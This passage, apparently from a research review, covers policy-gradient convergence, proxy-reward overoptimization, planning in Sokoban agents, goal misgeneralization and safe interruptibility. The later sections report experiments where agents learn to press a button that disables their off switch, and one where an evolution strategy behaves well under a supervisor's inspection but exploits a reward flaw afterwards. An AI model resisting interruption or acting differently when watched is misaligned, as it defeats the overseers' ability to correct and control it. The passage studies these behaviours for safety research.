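Sampling can also lock a policy into an action simply because the policy has taken it. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour and trace it partly to the baseline, the number that most policy-gradient methods subtract from the return. If the baseline is so low that every return is still positive after the subtraction, taking any action, good or bad, makes it more likely. The policy then takes that action more often and reinforces it again.

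One experiment ran a natural policy gradient 100 times, for 200 steps each, on a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of the runs ended on the arm with reward 0, and larger steps did worse. In a three-armed bandit, the baseline that gives the least noisy updates can provably lead to a worse arm permanently, while a noisier one always leads to the best arm. The average update direction is the same for every baseline, so an analysis of averages would miss this difference.

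A two-armed example without any baseline shows how large the effect can be. Both arms start at 50%, the rewards are fixed and positive, and the natural policy gradient uses one sampled action per update. To compensate for sampling, it adds η × reward / probability to the number of the arm it drew. Suppose η times the worse arm's reward is 1. If the first draw is the worse arm, its number rises by 1/0.5 = 2, which raises its probability to 0.881. A second draw adds 1/0.881 and raises it to 0.958, and a third raises it to 0.985. The chance of drawing the worse arm every time, forever, is

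$$0.5 \times 0.881 \times 0.958 \times 0.985 \times \cdots \approx 0.41$$

This calculation does not depend on the better arm's reward, so at least 41% of the runs would never try that arm even if its reward were a thousand times as large. Halving the step size lowers the figure to about 24%.

Plain softmax policy gradient behaves differently because its updates shrink as an arm becomes more probable. With the same rewards and step size, a draw of the worse arm widens the gap between the two numbers by 2(1 − p), where p is that arm's current probability. The chance that the learner has drawn only the worse arm develops as follows:

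| Draws so far | Natural policy gradient | Plain softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 41% | 17% |
| 100 | 41% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 0.5% |

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn this contrast into a general criterion. If the learner drew the same action forever and the total probability of all other actions shrank in proportion to 1/t^α, the committal rate for that action would be α. A method is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate for every worse action is at most 1. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, while natural policy gradient has an infinite rate.

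Mei and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of methods with no outside information about which action is best, a method can either be certain to reach the optimum, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster but sometimes fail permanently. They use this trade-off to explain why TRPO and PPO, two methods related to the natural gradient, give such different results with different random seeds. GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO, and Mei and colleagues leave open how such limits on each update change the trade-off. Their proofs also assume rewards without noise.

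Developers can reduce these failures by running a fast method several times and keeping the best result. If each run fails with probability 0.41, five independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. Turner thought such selection among runs too weak to matter, but here it makes up for most single-run failures. Chung and colleagues suggest drawing actions from a separate policy that keeps every action reasonably likely, and they prove that this leads to the best arm whatever the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that subtracting the value function, the policy's current expected return, is enough to make the sampled natural policy gradient converge to an optimal policy, at least with noise-free rewards. With two arms, drawing the worse one then makes it less likely to be drawn again, because its reward is below the average. GRPO's relative scores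 work in a roughly similar way.

Chung and colleagues also tested agents on a grid of four rooms with γ = 0.99. The two rooms next to the starting room contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains one worth 1. Averaged over 50 runs, agents with low baselines became predictable too early and tended to get stuck, and those with the lowest baseline stopped reaching any goal within the time limit. Agents with high baselines earned more but still did not fully converge to the optimal policy, which here has the longest horizon. Most practitioners regard the baseline as a way to reduce noise, but in this test it affected how close the agents came to the optimal policy.

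### Stopping short with the wrong reward

The cases so far involve a correct reward that the trained policy fails to maximize. Developers usually train on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, predicts that optimizing a proxy helps at first and then does harm.

In a small example, an agent divides its time between writing code, writing tests and idling. The developers value code at 2 per unit of time and tests at 1, but the proxy swaps these values. The agent starts with 20% code, 20% tests and 60% idling, and training moves the shares in the direction that increases the proxy fastest.

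| Stage | Code | Tests | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Idling has reached zero | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Proxy fully optimized | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first the agent spends idle time writing tests, which raises both rewards. Once no idle time is left, it can raise the proxy only by writing tests instead of code, which lowers the true reward. The partly trained agent therefore earns more true reward than the fully trained one, although both earn well below the 2.0 that an agent writing only code would earn.

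*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this for tabular environments in general. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. All possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, training at first improves both. Each time training reaches a face, it has to change direction, and the true reward may then start to fall.

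The study tested the prediction on grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the drop was less severe for agents with short horizons. The study measured optimization pressure by how strongly a policy favours the best actions. It computed each policy by value iteration, so it did not follow any policy-gradient run over time. One of its two measures of pressure is the entropy bonus, where a larger bonus means less pressure. This measure is therefore closer to the KL penalty in language-model training, which also holds a policy back from the full optimum, than to ending a run early.

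Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry. The developer estimates the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold. In the example, the angle is 60 degrees and the threshold is 1.22. The gain is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops training when idling reaches zero. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it was cautious, losing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

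These results weaken predictions of a trained system's faults that are based on the policy that best exploits its reward. If the worst exploits appear only after the last turn, a system whose training ends earlier will not have them, though a successor trained harder on the same reward might. Further optimization of an imperfect reward also often does no harm, as in the other 80.7% of cases.

### From tables to neural networks

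A bandit is a very small reinforcement-learning problem, so the negative result for bandits rules out any theorem guaranteeing that sampled natural gradients find the best policy on every task. The result does not show whether a particular network will get stuck on a particular task, because a network uses the same weights in many states.

The guarantees for tables and Li and colleagues' lower bound do not carry over to networks. In a table, reward changes the policy only in states that the agent visits, so the interruption states in the first example would keep their starting probabilities if they never came up in training. In a network, training on ordinary tasks also changes behaviour in unvisited states. If the network learns to push past obstacles of all kinds, it may treat an interruption as one more obstacle. Shared weights could also let it learn a chain of actions much faster than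 the lower bound suggests, by applying what it learned in one state to the next.

Agarwal and colleagues do prove bounds for policies with fewer adjustable numbers than a table would need. For a variant of the natural gradient and policies built on a fixed set of features, they bound the gap to any chosen comparison policy by a sum of three terms. One shrinks with more updates and another with more samples. The remaining term is

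$$\frac{\sqrt{4\,|\mathcal A|\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. ε_bias is the average squared error that the policy's estimates of action values, fitted to its own episodes, make in the states that the comparison policy would visit. More training on the same kind of episodes need not reduce it. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a typical error of 1 on values that can reach 100, the term is 283, which exceeds the largest possible return. The theorem then guarantees nothing.

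The tabular theorems are even less relevant to planning. They can show how quickly training finds far-sighted behaviour, but a table of probabilities can produce such behaviour without planning, as in the three-room example.

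## Experiments on planning and learned goals in agents trained from scratch

A table of probabilities can produce behavior that shows foresight without any planning, so evidence that reinforcement learning produces planners has to come from inside trained networks. The most detailed study is of a network of about a million weights that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network was trained from random weights, so none of its behavior comes from pretraining.

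### A network without built-in search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) keeps a small block of memory for each region of the board and updates it from the neighbouring blocks. The version that usually worked best, DRC(3,3), has three layers of this memory and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next.

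The DeepMind team trained it on 900,000 levels with an actor-critic method, a descendant of REINFORCE in which the network also estimates the expected return, and that estimate (the critic) serves as the baseline. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking a box off a target, and −0.01 for each move. The discount factor was 0.97. The table shows the share of new levels each network solved.

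| Network | Built-in planning method | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates future moves | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory without a grid) | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | value iteration | 12% | 56% |

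Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before the first move, while the board stayed the same and the network kept computing. The DRC agents then did about 5% better on levels of medium difficulty, while a simple LSTM did not improve.

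Behaviour of this kind is suggestive, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce it too.

### Finding the plan inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internals of a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained for 250 million steps. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

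To find plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had 160 adjustable numbers of its own, far too few to solve a puzzle. Probes given the raw board instead did much worse, so most of the information about later moves came from the network's own computation.

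When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and a complete solution often appeared very early in the episode. The routes also changed. In one hand-made level, the first route took a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the way to another box, but a few rounds of computation later, a longer route that worked had replaced it. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which resembles bidirectional search.

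A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the network's memory directly. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

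| Layer changed | Long walking path | Control | Long box route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The control figures for the walking path have standard deviations of over 30 points, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but its direction is the same in every layer.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) did similar work independently in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a network with 1.29 million weights for two billion steps and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, a reward 50 steps away has 22% of its full weight, so the network's predictions reached well beyond the steps that mattered most to its return.

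Their interventions worked less often. When they changed the memory to send a box in a different direction, the box went that way in 49% of cases. The figure rises to 82.5% if a case counts as a success when any of the three alternative directions works. This looser criterion allows for pushes that the network avoids because they lead to an obvious dead end. Changing the agent's predicted path worked in only 7% of cases, compared with 90% or more in Bush and colleagues' levels.

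Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. Bush and colleagues changed several squares at every step, on boards that offered two clear routes. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square that the agent or box occupied, so the rest of the memory still described the old route. When they stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan. Both groups' results also suggest that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and works out the agent's path afterwards. If so, changing only the agent's path should have little effect.

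### Extra computing time

Taufeeque and colleagues found that making the agent wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels that have long solutions. On the levels that the agent solved only with the wait, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without it, which can block the other boxes. During the wait, the plan that the probe read from the agent's memory became longer and more accurate.

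The agent also sometimes delays without being forced to, walking in a small circle and returning to the same square without touching a box. It does this mostly within the first five steps of a level. In this version of the game, each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and finishing earned a reward of 10. Ignoring discounting, a two-step circle therefore increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points.

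Several results suggest that the circles give the network time to compute:

- Six forced waiting steps removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- The accuracy of the plan rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 points at comparable times outside them.
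- When they retrained the network with a waiting action that cost less than moving, waiting replaced much of the circling.

A fixed set of responses to the board would gain nothing from such delays.

It is less clear whether the network compares alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and picking the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense, because they found no part of its memory that held the value of a plan, and the benefit of extra time did not track the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. Bush and colleagues interpret cases such as the abandoned corridor route as evaluation, but those are selected examples on hand-made levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) continues this work and describes planning at the level of the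 network's channels and kernels, the small learned filters that pass information between squares.

The evidence is therefore strong that this network predicts its distant moves and acts on the predictions, and weaker that it evaluates competing plans.

### What the planning depended on

Planning did not require a nearly optimal policy. In Taufeeque and colleagues' run, most of the benefit of extra time before acting appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. After 100 million steps, the network solved 95% of ordinary levels but only 48% of medium ones, compared with 99% and 77% at the end of training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that the copies with more accurate internal plans also gained most from extra time. Here finite training and small local updates did not prevent planning,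 and predicting it did not require the argument that the best policy plans.

When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, a smaller network, DRC(1,1), solved 33.5 percentage points fewer new levels than training levels, while the gap for DRC(3,3) was 6.5 points. With 1,000 training levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they practised on. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a large collection contains easy levels that an untrained agent sometimes solves, and those successes prepare it for harder ones. A network can overfit a level only if it has solved it at some point. The result fits Ngo and colleagues' argument that planning is an efficient way to use limited experience, although the larger network generalized better than the smaller one from the same experience.

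The architecture mattered as well. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes one pass per move, also contains a plan, but the plan predicts distant moves poorly. The ResNet has no memory between moves, so it cannot use waiting time. Both groups still found signs of a plan in it, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan influenced its moves. Of the networks tested, the plain LSTM most clearly lacks evidence of planning. It gained nothing from extra time, and its larger version solved only 74% of ordinary levels. However, none of the three studies probed either the LSTM or the plain convolutional network, which solved 92%, for a plan. A high score is therefore poor evidence for or against planning.

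The DRC's grid-shaped memory suits a game played on a grid, and it made the plan easy to find because each square has its own place in the memory. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The learned procedure also has a limited range. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that the network could handle larger boards, it solved some puzzles three to four times larger than those in training. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide, but no wider ones, however long it waited.

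### CoinRun and competence with the wrong goal

In Sokoban, finishing the puzzle and earning the reward always coincide, so the network's behaviour does not show which of several goals it learned. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which such goals can be separated. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the right end.

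Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, even though the reward function had been correct throughout. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training conditions remains competent but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal, and so earns little reward.

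The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because an agent heading for the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training collected the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels, only 3.63% above the baseline. Avoiding monsters and lava could account for that margin.

To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. An agent that chose its moves by looking for the highest estimate would have stayed at the wall. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes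 for the true goal, the coin.

Similar things happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The experiment most relevant to persistence used a game in which keys open chests and only opening chests gives a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. If staying switched on always came before reward, training might similarly lead an agent to pursue staying on even when it no longer helped. This route to persistence would require no planning, but it is a conjecture,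 and the keys experiment included no interruptions.

#### The effect of a few different levels

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that higher shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

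As in Paul Christiano's argument about agents that fool a checking program, all the training pressure to pursue the coin rather than go right comes from the few levels where the coin is not at the right end. This small share of levels was probably enough in CoinRun because exploration was easy. An agent that runs right still touches the misplaced coin in many of them, so the update can reinforce touching it over missing it.

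A small amount of variety in training is not always enough. In the maze, the agent kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the corner region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

#### What this implies about reward

The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to the claim that training on a reward yields an agent that pursues that reward. It performed very well in training, but when the levels were changed it ran past the coin, the only object that gave reward. This supports the narrower part of Alex Turner's argument, that selection cannot distinguish between goals that always coincide in training. It also shows that the choice between them is not random, since the same substitute goal appeared in run after run. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent is likely to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler for the network or gives more frequent feedback.

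However, these agents could hardly have become reward-seekers in the stronger sense that Michael Cohen describes. Their network had no memory and saw only the current image, so it had no record of past rewards to learn from. The experiment also shows little about planning, since a learned habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles would explain the results. Langosco and colleagues say that it does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, a term from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and others for when a trained model itself runs an optimization process.

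### Random seeds and early experience

Researchers usually repeat a training run with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the random events during training. Langosco and colleagues found the same mistaken goals across several seeds, so in their games the goal depended mainly on the levels, the network and the learning method.

Speed and final performance vary more. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five copies of each Sokoban network. Their learning curves for DRC(3,3) matched those of Guez and colleagues, but DRC(1,1) was less stable than in the original. Its performance differed widely between copies and swung sharply during training. An earlier replication of DRC(3,3) by another group learned much more slowly and reached a lower peak. Results can therefore depend on implementation details that are not part of any argument about rewards. For example, Taufeeque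 and colleagues found it very important not to rescale the advantages before each update.

The best-known work on early experience is *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022). It shows that agents that train repeatedly on stored experience can overfit to the earliest part of it and then learn poorly from what comes later. In one test, the team trained an agent very heavily on its first few experiences and then let it continue normally, and it did not recover. In another, a new network learned well from the data that an impaired agent had collected, which indicates that the fault lay in the agent's weights, not its data.

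To fix this, they reset part of the network, or sometimes all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Performance fell after each reset but quickly recovered, and the resets improved results both on Atari games with limited training experience and on simulated robot control.

A reset doesn't change the reward or the optimal policy, so the gain must come from the path that training takes. The size of the effect probably differs in on-policy training, which does not keep a long store of old data. For example, Langosco and colleagues' PPO agents trained on each batch three times before collecting a new one.

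### From small agents to large systems

Researchers can run experiments like the one with randomly placed coins because small agents take little computation to train. A CoinRun agent takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, while the Reflection Team's training run for its Beam model took about seven million processor-hours, over 200,000 times as much. No developer would repeat a run of that size a dozen times to test the effect of changing 2% of the tasks.

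These experiments show that a finite training run can produce planning of at least a limited kind, which supports Ngo and colleagues' expectation, and that a correct reward can produce a competent agent with the wrong goal. They are poor guides to how often either happens in language models, which train on far more varied tasks and start from a network that already has many habits. The largest model in the K2-Horizon series also has about 290,000 times as many weights as Taufeeque and colleagues' network. More training variety reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which suggests that larger systems might be less prone to the simplest substitute goals. But language-model tasks also offer many more goals that coincide with reward, and nobody knows which of them the added variety rules out.

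The methods are also hard to apply to language models. Bush and colleagues could test for a plan because they could guess its form, a direction for each square, and check the guess against the rest of the episode. A plan to finish a software project has no obvious equivalent of a square. If a probe finds nothing in a language model, the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing, so failing to find planning there is weaker evidence than finding it.

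## Experiments on interruption and shutdown in agents trained from scratch

The game with keys and chests showed that an agent can come to pursue something that merely preceded its reward, but nobody interrupted the agent in that experiment. Other researchers have built interruptions into small environments and found that one learning algorithm can learn to prevent the interruption while another, given the same rewards in the same environment, ignores it.

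*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because that job matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which gives no reward. Working outside therefore averages only about 0.5, so a robot that learns from its own results will stay indoors. The interventions changed what the robot learned, even though the designers chose the right reward.

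### Treating an interruption as the agent's own action

Orseau and Armstrong propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change of the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. While the interruption lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy such as "stop moving", so its record looks as if it had decided to stop. In state s, its actions then have the probabilities

$$\theta\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

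where π is the agent's own policy and π^INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if someone calls for an interruption in that state and 0 if not (it can also take values in between), and θ is the probability that the call takes effect.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In the paper's setup, the interruption button works with probability θ. This probability has to start below 1, because an agent that people always interrupt in some state never learns what its other actions there would do. It also has to approach 1, so that the button eventually works almost every time. Under one schedule that the paper proves sufficient, the button works about 93% of the time after a million steps.

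The proofs for ordinary learning algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. They therefore cover temporary interruptions, such as someone carrying a robot indoors and restarting it, but not permanent shutdown.

Orseau and Armstrong also consider a far more capable agent that no computer could run. It follows the best policy for the first model on its list that is consistent with everything it has seen, and it occasionally explores at random. They prove that this agent can be safely interruptible on average over time in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Even a highly idealized learner therefore need not resist interruption, provided its designers build interruptions in as overrides of its policy.

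### One interrupted step in two algorithms

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. Both mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. After each step they move the old estimate towards a new target, and only the last term of the target differs:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

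$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})\big]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the step size. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the value of a_next, the action the agent actually takes there.

Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In state 1 the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2 one action gives 1 and the other gives 0, and an interruption forces the agent to take the second. Without interruptions the agent can earn 1 at every step, so each state has a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

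Suppose both algorithms have learned the correct values for this uninterrupted case. The agent moves to state 2, and someone interrupts it there. With α = 0.5, the estimate for moving changes as follows:

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for moving to state 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of state 2 in the update | 2 (best action) | 1 (forced action) |
| Target | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
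| New estimate for moving | 2 | 1.75 |
| Estimate for staying in state 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Preferred action in state 1 | move | stay |

After one interruption, the Sarsa agent avoids the place where it happened. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the agent has good reason to keep avoiding that place, because moving is then worth less than 1.75 and staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8. The Q-learning agent keeps moving to state 2 and gets less reward.

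Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which its update draws a_next afresh from the agent's own policy even when an interruption forced a different action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, Safe Sarsa, learns the same policy as it would without interruptions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* makes the related point that how an algorithm treats interventions matters during training, but not for a finished policy that no longer learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once.

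### The off-switch gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested neural networks in a similar situation. An agent on a small grid has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor. It gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time, which holds it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button, but the button is away from the direct path, so reaching it takes extra steps.

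If, for example, the direct path takes 8 steps and the detour adds 4, an agent that presses the button earns 50 − 12 = 38. An agent that ignores it earns 42 half the time and −100 the other half, or −29 on average. The premise that the highest-return policy prevents interruption is therefore true here by a wide margin, although the task doesn't require the agent to have any view about its own survival.

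Leike and colleagues trained small networks with two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C is an on-policy actor-critic method related to REINFORCE. Rainbow extends DQN, which applies Q-learning to neural networks, and it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. The team trained 20 copies of each agent and discarded the worst quarter, partly because A2C was unstable, so the results describe the more successful runs.

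Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on which action the program recorded. When the agent tries to go left and the interruption makes it go up into a wall, the program can record either action. If it records "left", the network learns that going left in the corridor often leads nowhere. If it records "up", the value of going left depends only on the times when the agent went left. Leike and colleagues had to change their program to record "up". They also turned off a common feature that sums rewards over several steps before each update, because it makes Rainbow behave partly like an on-policy method.

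In another of their environments, an agent does worse if it ignores interference with its actions. The agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but the whisky makes 90% of its later actions random. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning estimates the value of later steps as if the agent could still act well. The same network learned to avoid the whisky when it was trained with Sarsa's update instead.

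### What different algorithms converge to

Leike and colleagues attributed these results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation fails in general. They extend the standard model with a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. The rule can represent an interruption, a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyzes the same setting, makes explicit that the agent observes the state but not the modification.

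Langlois and Everitt compare three ways of learning that all lead to the same optimal policies when nobody modifies the actions:

- Black-box search, such as an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps changes that raise total reward. It accounts for every modification, and may learn both to avoid places where modifications happen and to adjust the policy so as not to trigger them.
- Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without modifications. A version of Sarsa that they call Virtual Sarsa, essentially Safe Sarsa, does the same, although it learns on-policy.
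- Sarsa with the executed next action, which they call Empirical Sarsa, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. Sometimes no stable solution exists, but if one does, the algorithm converges to it.

They proved the convergence results for tables of values, assuming that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Their experiments with the off-switch and whisky environments, slightly simplified, gave the pattern that the theory predicts:

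| Algorithm | What the update uses | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best next action | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | a next action drawn from the policy | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | the next action as executed | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | the total reward of episodes | yes | no |

Each algorithm reached the same final policy in every run, though some Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies during training, probably because of a fixed step size. No algorithm behaved well in both environments. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers could get good behavior in both by choosing how to record each intervention. If they record the drunken robot's intended action and treat the random movement as part of the environment, Q-learning also learns to avoid the whisky. Q-learning would likewise avoid interruptions if designers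 recorded those as events in the environment.

Their most striking experiment gives the agent a reward with a flaw. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. For real, the rewards are 2 and 3. A supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation, and if it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, which earns −3. The environment also reverses the agent's initial choice 10% of the time. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 runs, and the average rewards follow from the rules:

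| Policy | Choice | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | real | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest behaviour, for comparison | real | completes the task | completes the task | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms, but it found the policy with the highest return, which behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw afterwards. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw openly, and the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable, because its attempts expose the error in the reward.

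The result also contradicts the first premise of the argument for persistence, that training moves a policy towards higher return. The Q-learning agent happened to start out behaving honestly, with a reward of nearly 2, and training then lowered its reward. Q-learning's updates raise the return the agent would get if nobody overrode its actions. Whether training favours persistence therefore depends on both the reward and what the update treats as the consequence of an action.

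### Policy gradients under interruption

Current training of language models descends from REINFORCE, so how policy-gradient methods respond to interruption matters more than how Q-learning does. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only on a task with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, in which a filter mostly executes the actions that the policy makes unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action, so that the filter would pick better ones, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the two better actions and earned −0.54, slightly less than Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

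The update formula gives a clearer prediction when the agent can disable the off switch in advance, because the return that follows an early action includes everything the agent later loses through interruption. In the numerical example for the warehouse grid, episodes with the button press return 38 and the others −29 on average, so the updates make pressing more frequent, which agrees with A2C's behaviour. For this class of algorithm, the argument for persistence holds in the gridworld without assuming an optimal policy, since a million steps of ordinary training were enough to produce the behaviour.

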